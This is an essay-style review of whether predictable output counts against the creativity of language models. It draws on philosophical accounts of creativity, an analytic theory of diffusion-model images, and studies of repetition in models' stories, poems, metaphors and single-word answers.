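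How much this kind of prediction counts against creativity also depends on who makes it and how detailed it is. An editor who has read fifty stories may see a rule that a reader of one story can't. The rule counts only against the choices it predicts. Someone who correctly guessed that a model would compare time to a river could reasonably call that choice unoriginal, but the guess wouldn't show that what the model said about the river was unoriginal.

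### Two forecasts of a sonnet

A forecaster who knows that a writer's next poem will be a sonnet can use a very simple rule to predict that it will have fourteen lines, and probably to predict its rhyme scheme. That success is hardly a reason to call the poem uncreative. The fourteen-line rule holds for 152 of the 154 sonnets Shakespeare published in 1609. This shows that he mostly kept to a form he had inherited, but not whether he was creative within it.

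The forecast also doesn't predict most of the poem. Suppose the writer is a language model, one in eight of its poems is a sonnet, and a particular sonnet has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Learning that the next poem will be a sonnet supplies 3 of the 150 bits needed to specify that sonnet, which leaves 147. The writer's choice of form may be unoriginal, but that doesn't show that its other choices are.

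A second forecaster can write out the whole sonnet in advance. Whether this counts against the writer's creativity depends on how the forecaster does it. If the forecaster found the writer's draft, the successful prediction is no evidence about how the writer composed the sonnet. If the forecaster ran an exact copy of the model from the same seed, the copy went through the same process as the original. Any creativity in that process was present in both, so the forecast gives no reason to deny it to either.

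The forecaster might instead have noticed that the writer uses one template for every sonnet and changes only the name of the lighthouse. With the template and the name, anyone could produce the poem in a minute. Here the successful prediction does count against the sonnet's creativity, because it reveals a formula that accounts for nearly every word, although the sonnet would have been just as formulaic if nobody had noticed the template.

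## The view that predictable writing can still be creative

Some philosophers hold that a text can be creative even if it has causes, can be explained and was correctly predicted, provided that the writer neither copied it nor produced it by routine.

### Which causes creativity excludes

In *Explaining creativity*, Kronfeldner (2017) defends this view first by arguing that a paradox follows if creativity requires freedom from all causes, as Hausman thought. If an act with a causal explanation is never creative, then anyone who tries to explain a creative act must either fail or find that it wasn't creative. This follows from the definition alone, so no research on poets or machines could change it.

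The definition then faces a dilemma. If everything people do has natural causes, nobody has ever been creative, although almost everyone agrees that some people are. If people are free from causes, everybody is creative, because philosophers usually take this freedom to belong to all human beings or to none. Even casting a vote would then count as creative, and no one could be more creative than anyone else.

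Kronfeldner replaces freedom from all causes with partial independence from two. Originality is partial independence from an original that the creator might have copied, either directly or by learning from someone else how to make it. Spontaneity is partial independence from what the creator already knew, such as a method or routine. A potter who makes another pot in her teacher's style lacks originality. If she invents her own technique and then uses it for every pot, she is original but no longer spontaneous. The independence is only partial because creative people also build on what they and others know.

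Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist Friedrich Kekulé, who was trying to work out the structure of benzene. By his own account, he dozed off by the fire and dreamed of atoms twisting like snakes. One snake bit its own tail, and he woke with the idea that the molecule was a ring. Historians doubt this story, and Kronfeldner uses it only as an illustration. If it is true, the dream presumably had ordinary causes. Kekulé had studied architecture, which may have trained his visual imagination, and he might have seen snakes at a zoo. These causes don't make his idea any less creative, because they had nothing to do with benzene. The idea would have been less creative if he had taken it from a drawing of the ring in a colleague's notebook.

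Kronfeldner calls such influences coincidental. They make creative ideas hard to predict in practice, but they are still causes, so someone who knew enough about Kekulé's brain and his visit to the zoo might have predicted the dream. On her account, that prediction would not have made his idea less creative. She also thinks his knowledge and determination to solve the problem had already made him likely to find the answer.

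To judge the lighthouse story, Kronfeldner would have to ask whether the model took the drowning from a story in its training data, and whether it ends every story that way. A forecaster's success may be evidence about the second question, but it provides little evidence about the first.

### Surprise and three kinds of creativity

Boden's definition seems less favourable to predictable writing, because it requires a creative product to be surprising as well as new and valuable. If "surprising" meant that nobody could have expected the product, a poem that someone had forecast well would not count as creative. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden is mainly interested in how a creator makes something surprising, and she distinguishes three ways of doing it.

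Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way, as in a horse with wings or Niels Bohr's comparison of an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules of an existing style already allow. Boden's example is Dickens's description of Scrooge, which puts seven adjectives in front of one noun. Few readers would expect this, but English grammar already allowed it. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and Kekulé gave up the assumption that molecules form open chains.

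Paul and Stokes report in *Attributing Creativity* Boden's view that transformation surprises people most, because its results were impossible under the old rules. Transformation is probably also the hardest kind of creativity to predict. Someone forecasting a combination can list the candidates. A thousand familiar ideas form 499,500 pairs, so a forecaster who gave each pair the same probability would have a log loss of about 19 bits. A forecaster who considers only what the old rules permit gives a transformed work a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite when one appears. But this applies only to forecasters who rely on the rules. Someone with an exact copy of the writer could predict all three kinds equally well.

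Boden's distinction between two kinds of novelty implies that a work can be creative if it is new to its creator, even if it is not new in history. Kronfeldner explains this by arguing that an earlier work makes a later one less creative only if the earlier work influenced it.

This condition is harder to check for a language model than for a child who reinvents an old joke. A model is trained on so much published text that any old joke it produces was quite possibly in its training data. So almost anything new to the model would also be new to the published record.

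### Why randomness is not enough

Unpredictability alone does not make writing creative. Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its stories harder to predict, but not necessarily better. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the sampler gives each one the same chance at every step. Each token then carries 16.6 bits, so a 260-token story carries about 4,300. No story of that length could be harder to predict, but it would be gibberish.

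At ordinary settings, anything that makes "and then climbs down again" a good last line comes from the prompt or the model's computations, not from the seed. Keeping the seed secret makes the line harder to predict, but it doesn't make the line better.

A random draw differs from the coincidental influences in Kekulé's dream, although both arise independently of the problem. Kekulé recognised that the snake's shape fitted his problem, whereas a random number such as 0.37 contains nothing that could fit a poem about a lighthouse.

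Some psychologists give chance a larger role. Donald Campbell argued that anyone who goes beyond what is already known must go "blindly", producing variations and keeping the good ones, much as natural selection does. Kronfeldner replies that people's knowledge usually guides their ideas, so Campbell's claim is false if "blind" means unguided by knowledge. The claim is true if "blind" means only that people can't be sure in advance that an idea will work, but then it describes creativity without explaining how anyone has a good idea.

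In the preprint *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that a monkey at a typewriter that occasionally produces a good poem isn't creative, because its poems are accidents and don't come from an ability to write more. But they also think that a system that only follows rules will end up repeating itself, so creativity requires some controlled unpredictability, which settings such as temperature can supply. A model does need some variation to write fifty different stories, but this could come from the prompt. A model at temperature zero can answer fifty different requests with fifty different stories, and anyone who can rerun the model can predict them all.

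Tests that reward only novelty can score noise as creative. In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers list words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, so words picked at random from a dictionary should score well. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) proposes a version in which the words must suit a given context and novelty is measured only in relation to that context. On this version, smaller model families often appeared the most creative, while more advanced families gave answers that were more appropriate but less novel.

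### Measuring copying instead of predictability

If Kronfeldner is right, a test of a model's originality should measure how much the model copied, and predictability is beside the point. An early attempt was the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, based on how much of a text someone could assemble from passages already on the web. They choose a minimum length L and find every sequence of at least L words in the text that also occurs in a large collection of web pages. They then calculate:

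uniqueness(L) = words outside all the matching sequences ÷ all words in the text

Creativity Index = the sum of uniqueness(L) over a range of values of L

If "has learned to" is the only sequence of three or more words in the line "The lamp has learned to light itself" that occurs on the web, the line's uniqueness at L = 3 is 57%, because four of its seven words are outside the match. At L = 4 there are no matches, so its uniqueness is 100%. A second version of the index also counts close paraphrases as matches.

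Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for matches to novels, poems and speeches by people and by five models or model families, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. The human texts' index was higher by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Training on human preferences lowered the models' index by an average of 30%. These models are obsolete, so the gaps are poor evidence about current models.

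One of their results still bears on the difference between randomness and originality. When they let ChatGPT sample from a larger share of its probable tokens, the index rose, but by no more than chance could explain. More random sampling makes a text harder to predict, but here it didn't make the text measurably less like what was already on the web. If a model wrote the same new lighthouse story fifty times, the index would be equally high each time, even though the story would have become easy to predict.

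The index measures resemblance, which is not quite the same as copying. Two writers can write the same phrase independently, and a model can borrow a plot while changing every word. The index also doesn't measure value, so nonsense can score well.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined this second weakness in *Death of the Novel(ty)* by asking 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction by people and by models. The writers judged whether marked expressions were novel, made sense and fitted their context, and the researchers counted an expression as creative if it met all three conditions. The researchers also measured novelty by how improbable each expression was, based on which words usually follow one another in a collection of trillions of words. This measure therefore also reflects how hard the expression is to predict from existing text.

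Less predictable expressions were more likely to be creative, with each increase of one standard deviation in unpredictability roughly doubling the odds. But about 91% of the writers' judgements of the least predictable quarter of expressions were that they weren't creative. This figure is less striking given that the writers rated only about 7% of all marked expressions as novel.

More important for this question, about a quarter of the creative expressions were more predictable than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as vivid and emotional foreshadowing. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was far less predictable but was judged not to fit its context. Professional writers can evidently find a phrase creative even when its words follow one another in familiar ways. The measure doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted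 that the author would use the phrase at that point in the story.

### A theory that predicts individual images

The best example of researchers using an understanding of how a system works to predict its creative work involves images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) predicted individual pictures made by small image generators and still described the generators as creative.

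A diffusion model learns from images to which a computer has added noise, in stages, until only static remains. At each stage, the model learns how to change the pixels to remove the noise. To make a new image, it starts from fresh static and removes noise step by step.

If the model learned this task perfectly, it could only reproduce its training images. At each step, the ideal model works out how likely it is that the noisy image began as each of the training images, and moves the pixels towards all of them in proportion:

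direction(x) = Σ Wᵢ(x) × (√a · yᵢ − x) ÷ (1 − a)

Here x is the noisy image, yᵢ is a training image and Wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of yᵢ. The number a is 1 for a clean image and 0 for pure noise. If x is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, that image becomes more probable, so the next step moves x closer to it, which makes it more probable still. By the last step, x is an exact copy of that image. Anything new that a diffusion model produces must therefore come from its failure to learn the task perfectly.

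Kamb and Ganguli traced this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The first is locality, meaning the change to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. The second is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then derived the best a network could do under these limits.

With equivariance alone, the network could produce only shifted copies of its training images. With locality alone, each small region of the picture moves towards a patch of some training image, and distant regions can end up with patches from different images, but each patch can only appear in the same position as in its training image. With both, any patch can appear anywhere, except that the edges of the picture provide some information about the position of nearby pixels. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a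 patch mosaic, in which each pixel takes the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

In their simplest example, the training set contains one black image and one white image, and each pixel depends on the three-by-three square around it. The only rule for the finished picture is that every pixel matches the majority colour of its square. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this rule. On a 32-by-32 image whose opposite edges join, these stripes alone allow about 4.9 million different pictures, although the network was trained on only two.

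To test the theory, the researchers gave it the same starting noise as a trained network, much as one might fix a language model's seed. Their process makes no further random draws. They measured from the network how large the patches should be at each step, computed a picture from the training images, and compared it with the network's picture. They scored the match by r², which is 1 when the two agree perfectly. They report medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four sets of small images, which show handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and celebrities' faces. In their detailed results, individual networks range from 0.89 to 0.96.

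The theory even predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

This is much better evidence of understanding than a prediction from a copy of the network. Apart from the patch sizes, the theory uses nothing from the trained network, and it explains why the pictures are new and why some go wrong. But it isn't simple to use, because its formula adds up contributions from every patch in the training data, as Neogi and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*. Their own theory has far fewer parameters, but it predicts how distant parts of a picture come to depend on one another rather than individual pictures.

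The original theory also fits less well when a network has attention, a mechanism that lets each part of an image draw on all the others. On 100 pictures from one such network, the theory's predictions had a median r² of about 0.77, compared with about 0.48 for a theory that the network only memorises its training images. The network often seemed to have made a recognisable object out of the mosaic that the original theory predicted.

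The length of training matters too. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), local theories matched trained networks most closely after 10 to 30 passes through 10,000 training images. With further training, the pictures became more coherent overall and less like mosaics. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, add that researchers have proposed several explanations of why diffusion models don't just memorise, and that it is unclear how these interact. Locality and equivariance may therefore explain small, briefly trained networks much better than they explain the image generators most people use.

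### Combination or patchwork

Kamb and Ganguli call what these networks do combinatorial creativity, which resembles the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Someone with a deflationary view could accept the whole theory and conclude that the networks only make patchworks of other people's pictures.

The objection has some force because the patches do come from the training images, but its strength depends largely on their size. A one-pixel patch is just a colour, and nobody thinks that painters copy when they use existing colours, whereas a patch as large as the picture is a copy. Similarly, every poet uses existing words, but one who took whole stanzas from other poets would find it harder to claim the poem as original. To show that a picture is unoriginal, the deflationist has to show that the borrowed pieces are large enough to contain most of what is interesting about it.

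A new arrangement of the pieces may have little value. In the purely local theory, nothing ensures that the whole picture makes sense, so the result can be trousers with three legs. This seems a stronger reason to doubt the networks' creativity than the accuracy of the theory's predictions. If the researchers had measured the patch sizes badly and the theory's r² had been only 0.5, the networks would still have made the same pictures from the same patches.

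### What a comparable theory of text would need

A comparable theory of text could also start from a model that fits its training data perfectly. After any passage from the data, such a model would give each possible next word a probability equal to how often that word followed the passage in the data. Most long passages occur only once, so the model would reproduce the rest of the document. There are no such frequencies for a passage that isn't in the data, such as a new request for a lighthouse story. The theory would have to explain what the model does in these cases, which include nearly all creative writing.

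Locality is unlikely to provide the answer, because today's leading language models use attention, and the last line of a story may depend on the first. The theory would also need to account for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which changes what the model writes.

One different token can send the rest of a predicted story in another direction, even if the theory is almost right about every probability. A predicted picture, by contrast, can be slightly wrong in every pixel and still match the real one closely. It would be fairer to score the theory by comparing its probabilities for each next token with the model's own, counting only the log loss above the model's entropy.

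No theory of this kind seems to exist as of October 2026, though the field is too large and fast-moving to be certain. The nearest work may be *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which includes experiments on a text diffusion model trained to fill in hidden characters. The researchers compared each text the model generated with the most similar passage in the training data and counted the matching characters. At first, training improved the model's predictions of text it hadn't seen. Later, the model began to reproduce its training text, and the time before this happened grew in proportion to the amount of training data. This result helps predict when a model will start to copy, but not what it will write before then.

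### Whether creativity needs an intention

Some philosophers deny that language models are creative, for a reason unrelated to prediction. Gaut imagines a person who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says the person wasn't creative, because the picture came about purely by luck.

Paul and Stokes conclude that a creative work must come from its creator's agency. They point out that people use "creative" as a term of praise, and that nobody deserves praise for something they aren't responsible for. They also think that someone asked to justify calling a Jackson Pollock painting creative would probably describe how he worked, including how he dripped and threw paint. They don't regard any one of their arguments as conclusive.

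If creativity requires intention, and language models have no intentions, then a model's story isn't creative, however predictable or surprising it is. A poet who says she will write a sonnet about her father, and then does, is easier to predict because she has an intention, and nobody would call her less creative for it.

Pearson and colleagues reject the requirement. They observe that several philosophers call AI systems creative while denying that these systems have intentions. They also found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news reports. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the phrase can also appear in denials that AI is creative.

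Pearson and colleagues build on a comparison by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who likens a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, so the harmony is no accident even if nobody intended it. They object that a single success could still be a fluke. In their view, calling someone creative means inferring that the person can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Stating an intention and then carrying it out is good evidence of this ability, and so is a long record of success, but the spilled paint provides no such evidence.

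On this account, creativity even requires a certain kind of predictability. An observer must be able to expect more good, original work from the same source, but need not know what it will be. Similarly, Yudkowsky is confident that Kasparov will win at chess, even though he doesn't know which moves Kasparov will make.

Prediction also affects who deserves credit for a story. Some people argue that the intention behind a model's story belongs to those who designed, trained or prompted the model. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can accurately foresee what the model will write, so they can't have intended it. This reply becomes weaker as people get better at predicting models. Suppose an editor knows that a child narrator nearly always leads to a drowning, and asks for a child narrator for that reason. The editor intended the drowning and deserves some of the credit for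 it, but didn't intend the particular sentences the model wrote about it, so any credit for those belongs to someone or something else.

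## How predictable the stories, poems and metaphors of language models are

Predicting the structure of a story is a useful test of understanding only if the model's writing has some regularity that doesn't come from the request. If a model chose evenly among thousands of settings, names and endings, even someone who understood it perfectly could predict little about its next story. If it made the same choices nearly every time, anyone who had counted the choices in its earlier stories could predict a great deal about the next one without understanding the model. Researchers disagree about how regular the writing is, partly because they measure different features and compare them with different things.

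### Settings and names

A current model asked for a story, with no further instructions, is quite likely to write one with a lighthouse in it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests such as "Tell me a story". The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. At least one of eleven such words appeared in 88.3%. Anthropic's model titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so someone who guessed that title every time would be right more often than not.

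The stories averaged 640 words. In a collection of 2,700 recent novels, "lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words, so at most about 0.35% of passages of that length contain it. A forecaster who used this figure as the probability of a lighthouse would have an expected log loss of about 4.2 bits. Learning the true share of stories with a lighthouse would reduce the loss to 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. The forecaster would have learned a lot about these models but still couldn't say whether the next story will have a lighthouse.

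Only someone who has seen many of the stories can make this forecast. A person who asks for one story and gets Elias may well find him original. The forecast also depends on the request containing so little detail. Hamilton and Mimno mention seeing similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they studied only simple ones, so a story about two sisters who run a garage might be much harder to forecast.

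### The dispute over metaphors

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the broadest claim that models repeat themselves and one another. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are mostly unrelated.

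In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' answers in two dimensions and saw a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as describing "just two primary clusters". Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes only "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection".

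In the reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a two-dimensional plot captures only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings of such answers. They also labelled the metaphors in 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. In the newer answers that they collected themselves, a river appeared in 80.5%, and many other images appeared more rarely. The reanalysis is therefore evidence against the two clusters, but it makes the river look more predictable, at least to someone who knows what models usually write about time.

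Time is also an unusually easy topic to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance, including love, silence and food. Answers about time varied the least within individual models, and the third least when the researchers pooled the models. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for only about half of the classifiable answers, so a forecaster who knows the most common metaphor for each topic will be right much less often overall than when predicting the river for time.

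Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection was to how Jiang and colleagues interpreted similarity. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers as a baseline, and these had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs, depending on how they identified the ideas, had a similarity above 0.8. The same-request pairs that Jiang and colleagues had measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remained after this correction.

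A high similarity score is of little use to a forecaster. The two answers may share an idea expressed in different words, or only a style, and the score doesn't identify the idea. When metaphors, settings or plot events are labelled and counted, the forecaster can at least name a specific one to expect.

### Single words

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem with embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. Each model answered 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. When Parikh told the models just to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

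For each model, Parikh calculated what amounts to the log loss of a forecaster who has never seen that model's answers and relies on a tally of everyone else's:

loss on an answer = −log₂ [(times the other models gave it + 1) ÷ (all the other models' answers + V)]

Here V is the number of distinct answers in the category. Because 1 is added to every count, an answer that no other model gave gets a large penalty instead of an infinite one. Claude Opus 4.5 was the easiest model to forecast, with an average loss of 1.00 bits, which means the tally typically gave its answers a probability of about one half. The hardest was Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, with a loss of 5.30 bits, or a probability of about one in 39. With temperature set to zero, Phi-4's loss was still 3.32 bits. Random sampling can't explain this remaining loss, so the other models must be a poor guide to Phi-4's most likely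 answers.

Models that don't give the most common answer often give the same alternative. For condiments, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. The most common answers also seem stable, changing over three months in only two of the 31 categories that Parikh retested with 41 of the models.

Models' answers are similarly concentrated in the Divergent Association Task, which asks for unrelated words and calls for more creativity than naming a tree. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave this task to six small models. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all the words it produced. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three of the model families they tested. Someone with a tally of a model's previous answers could therefore guess many of its words, although a reader who saw only one list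 might think a word like "xylophone" was original.

### Words, openings and rhymes in poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Models also wrote the requests, so that no single phrasing would dominate. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems, so a forecaster can expect it without knowing which model wrote a poem. Other common words varied by model, and predicting them requires knowing the model. OpenAI's smaller open model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

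Openings were repetitive too. About one in six poems by the Ministral models began "in twilight's hush". That is a high rate for three exact words, given how many ways a poem can begin, but predicting that any one of these poems would begin this way would still be wrong about five times out of six.

Matthews and Hamilton also compared whole poems by the same model, in the same form and on the same topic. They divided the number of distinct content words two poems shared by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. Haiku had the highest average score, 0.159, and couplets the lowest, 0.082. For comparison, two haiku about prison by different models, which begin "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine", share three content words out of about 19 and score 0.16. So even in haiku, the most repetitive form, most of the content words in one poem don't appear in another.

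The models' rhymes were more concentrated than those in published poetry. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a set of poems by people. Matthews and Hamilton warn that this comparison is rough, because the human set contains only 1,442 poems, doesn't match the models' mix of forms and topics, and comes from a foundation that selects good poetry. The difference in size alone can raise the models' share, because a larger collection accumulates more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

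The study doesn't show how predictable form is, because most of the requests specified the form and Matthews and Hamilton didn't measure whether the poems kept to it. Predicting that a model will write a haiku when asked for one shows only that it follows instructions.

### Plots

A forecaster interested in structure will care more about events than words. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and sampled 100 continuations. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he said the second right, and in 16 he mentioned a bakery. None resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away.

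To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divided a story into segments. They cut the story off after each segment and had a model write many alternative continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checked how many continuations contained a version of a later event. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from the first j segments that contain the event in segment i, the uniqueness of that event is:

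uniqueness of segment i = −Σ λʲ log pᵢⱼ ÷ Σ λʲ

Both sums run over the cut-off points before segment i. Each −log pᵢⱼ is the log loss of someone who has read the first j segments and forecasts the event from the model's own continuations. The constant λ is less than 1, so the earliest forecasts count most. An event that someone could foresee from the first sentence therefore scores lower than one that became likely only just before it happened.

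Xu and colleagues applied this method to 100 stories, taken from Reddit posts and summaries of television episodes, and to stories GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. The models' stories often repeated combinations of odd plot details, sometimes across both models, while the continuations seldom reproduced events from the human stories. This makes plot events predictable to anyone who can sample the model many times. They point out that a story that seems original to someone new to a model's writing can seem stale to someone who has read many of its stories, which might explain why earlier studies disagreed about how creative models are. The scores correlated moderately with how surprising people found each segment, so readers without such experience could also recognize predictable events to some extent.

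The low match between GPT-4's plots and the human plots is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that GPT-4 doesn't write what those people wrote, but it doesn't show how often people would repeat one another. These models are also old now.

The characters in models' stories also follow patterns. *CASPER in the Machine*, a 2026 study of models from four families, found that these characters were more likely than those in human-written stories to change and to reach a definite conclusion. Most of the human stories left something about their characters unresolved. An editor who had read the study could therefore reasonably expect a model to settle what becomes of the keeper, without knowing what that would be.

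### How varied people are

Schaeffer and colleagues note that people repeat one another too, since many would complete "as busy as a" the same way. They criticize Jiang and colleagues for collecting no human answers, so the models' preference for comparing time to a river could mean that they have lost variety or that they reflect how people talk about time.

The prediction criterion can be applied despite this gap. If 85% of a model's metaphors are rivers, a forecaster can predict rivers regardless of what people write. Human answers would still help to set the baseline for judging how much the forecaster has learned. They also matter to anyone who thinks predictable writing is uncreative, because people's writing may be predictable too.

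Parikh made a partial comparison using an older study in which American undergraduates listed members of various categories. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. Countries were one exception, as 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

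The conditions differed because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word. Each model also answered eight times and each student only once, so Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The models still agreed more, with 75% of votes going to the favourite answer, compared with 34% for people.

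*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used human judges and three automatic methods to compare stories by ten models with human stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, where many people answer the same prompt. The models' stories were consistently more similar to each other than the human ones were. The most advanced models in particular tended towards a generic story that resembled individual human stories but didn't capture their variety as a group.

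This largely supplies the baseline that the metaphor research lacked, though for a different kind of writing. It may overstate human variety, because Reddit users choose which prompts to answer and can read earlier replies, which gives them a reason and a chance to write something different. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) uses the same source for three prompts that drew many responses. It keeps even duplicate human answers in its baseline, because repetition among people is part of what the baseline has to measure.

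Other comparisons also found less variety in models' writing than in people's. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people and models wrote metaphors for how the same four situations feel. The models wrote as various personas, including people with different native languages, but no group of personas reached the human range of variety. Dhingra (2026) reports in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that Moon and colleagues found that each additional model essay added less variety to a collection than an additional human essay did, and that the model essays' contribution shrank faster as the collection grew.

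A group of people is arguably the wrong comparison for a single model. Nobody knows how varied one novelist's stories would be if she wrote fifty from the same prompt and forgot each one before starting the next. She might often repeat characters and plots.

### How training narrows the choices

Yang and colleagues found that most of the fall in entropy between a base model and an assistant occurred during training on example answers, and later results are largely consistent with this. Parikh tested intermediate versions of three open models. In the largest, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after training on examples, and only to 57% by the end of training.

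Much of the preference existed before this training. Parikh gave the base models a short list of the most popular answers in each category and checked which one each model assigned the highest probability. The overall favourite ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. "Serendipity" was an exception, as the largest base model never picked it in 199 attempts, while the version trained on examples picked it 14% of the time. Later training reduced this to 2%.

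*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two kinds of assistant across 15 tasks. One lost 62% of the base model's variety during training on examples. The other lost only 38% at that stage and lost variety most sharply during training on preferences between answers. Which stage reduces variety most therefore depends on the developer's data and methods. The base model's answers were more diverse in creative writing than on any other task, so creative writing had the most variety to lose.

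*Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that studies of this effect have rarely examined creative writing, and that the few that have usually compare a base model with one finished assistant. This makes it hard to tell which stage of training changed the stories.

Developers want some narrowing of a model's output. Dhingra observes that people expect the same answer every time they ask for the capital of France, but different answers when they ask for ideas. Training that makes a model more consistent for factual questions or for safety can reduce variety in its fiction as a side effect.

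### Why a tally is not an explanation

Counting the settings in 20,000 stories doesn't explain why the models write about lighthouses, and the most obvious explanations are wrong.

Hamilton and Mimno tested whether models simply repeat what is common in their training data, using OLMo 3, whose training data is public. The name "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in published novels, and about as rare on the web as in novels. Of the 78,958 stories used in training OLMo 3 to be an assistant, only about 4% contained any of the eleven favourite words. Many of the rest were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from borrowed characters and sexual material, leaving stories about lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

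The hypothesis is still only a guess, but unlike the tally, it makes a testable prediction. If developers trained the same model on a wide range of inoffensive stories, it should have more safe alternatives, and Elias should appear less often. If he appeared just as often, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Parikh's results also count against the idea that models echo common words. The models' favourite answer was the one most common in ordinary English, of all the answers they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories. If the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the favourites would have had an average share of 12%, but their actual share was 63%. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked.

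A tally can also fail to predict answers after a seemingly trivial change in wording. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", diamond made up 30% of the answers, just ahead of sapphire. When Parikh asked for "a precious stone", it made up 88%. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Someone who understood how the wording affects the choice would have expected a change and, ideally, known its direction.

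New versions of a model cause a similar problem. DeepSeek's v3.2 and v3-0324 come from the same base model, but their favourite answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. A tally for the older version would have wrongly predicted the newer version's favourites in those categories, and nothing in the tally would have revealed the error.

Tallies are still useful. They show which regularities need explaining and provide a baseline that an explanation should beat. If a researcher claims to have found what inside a model produces Elias, they should be able to predict when he will stop appearing, because anyone with the tally already knows how often he appears.

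### Default answers and abilities

Frequencies describe what models write under particular requests and settings. A model that begins one in six of its poems with the same three words may be able to write thousands of other openings. Matthews and Hamilton found evidence of such unused ability in rhyme. Every model produced at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs, even when they counted only rhymes within two lines of each other. They describe the models as lazy because the models still rely on a few rhymes when they can produce so many.

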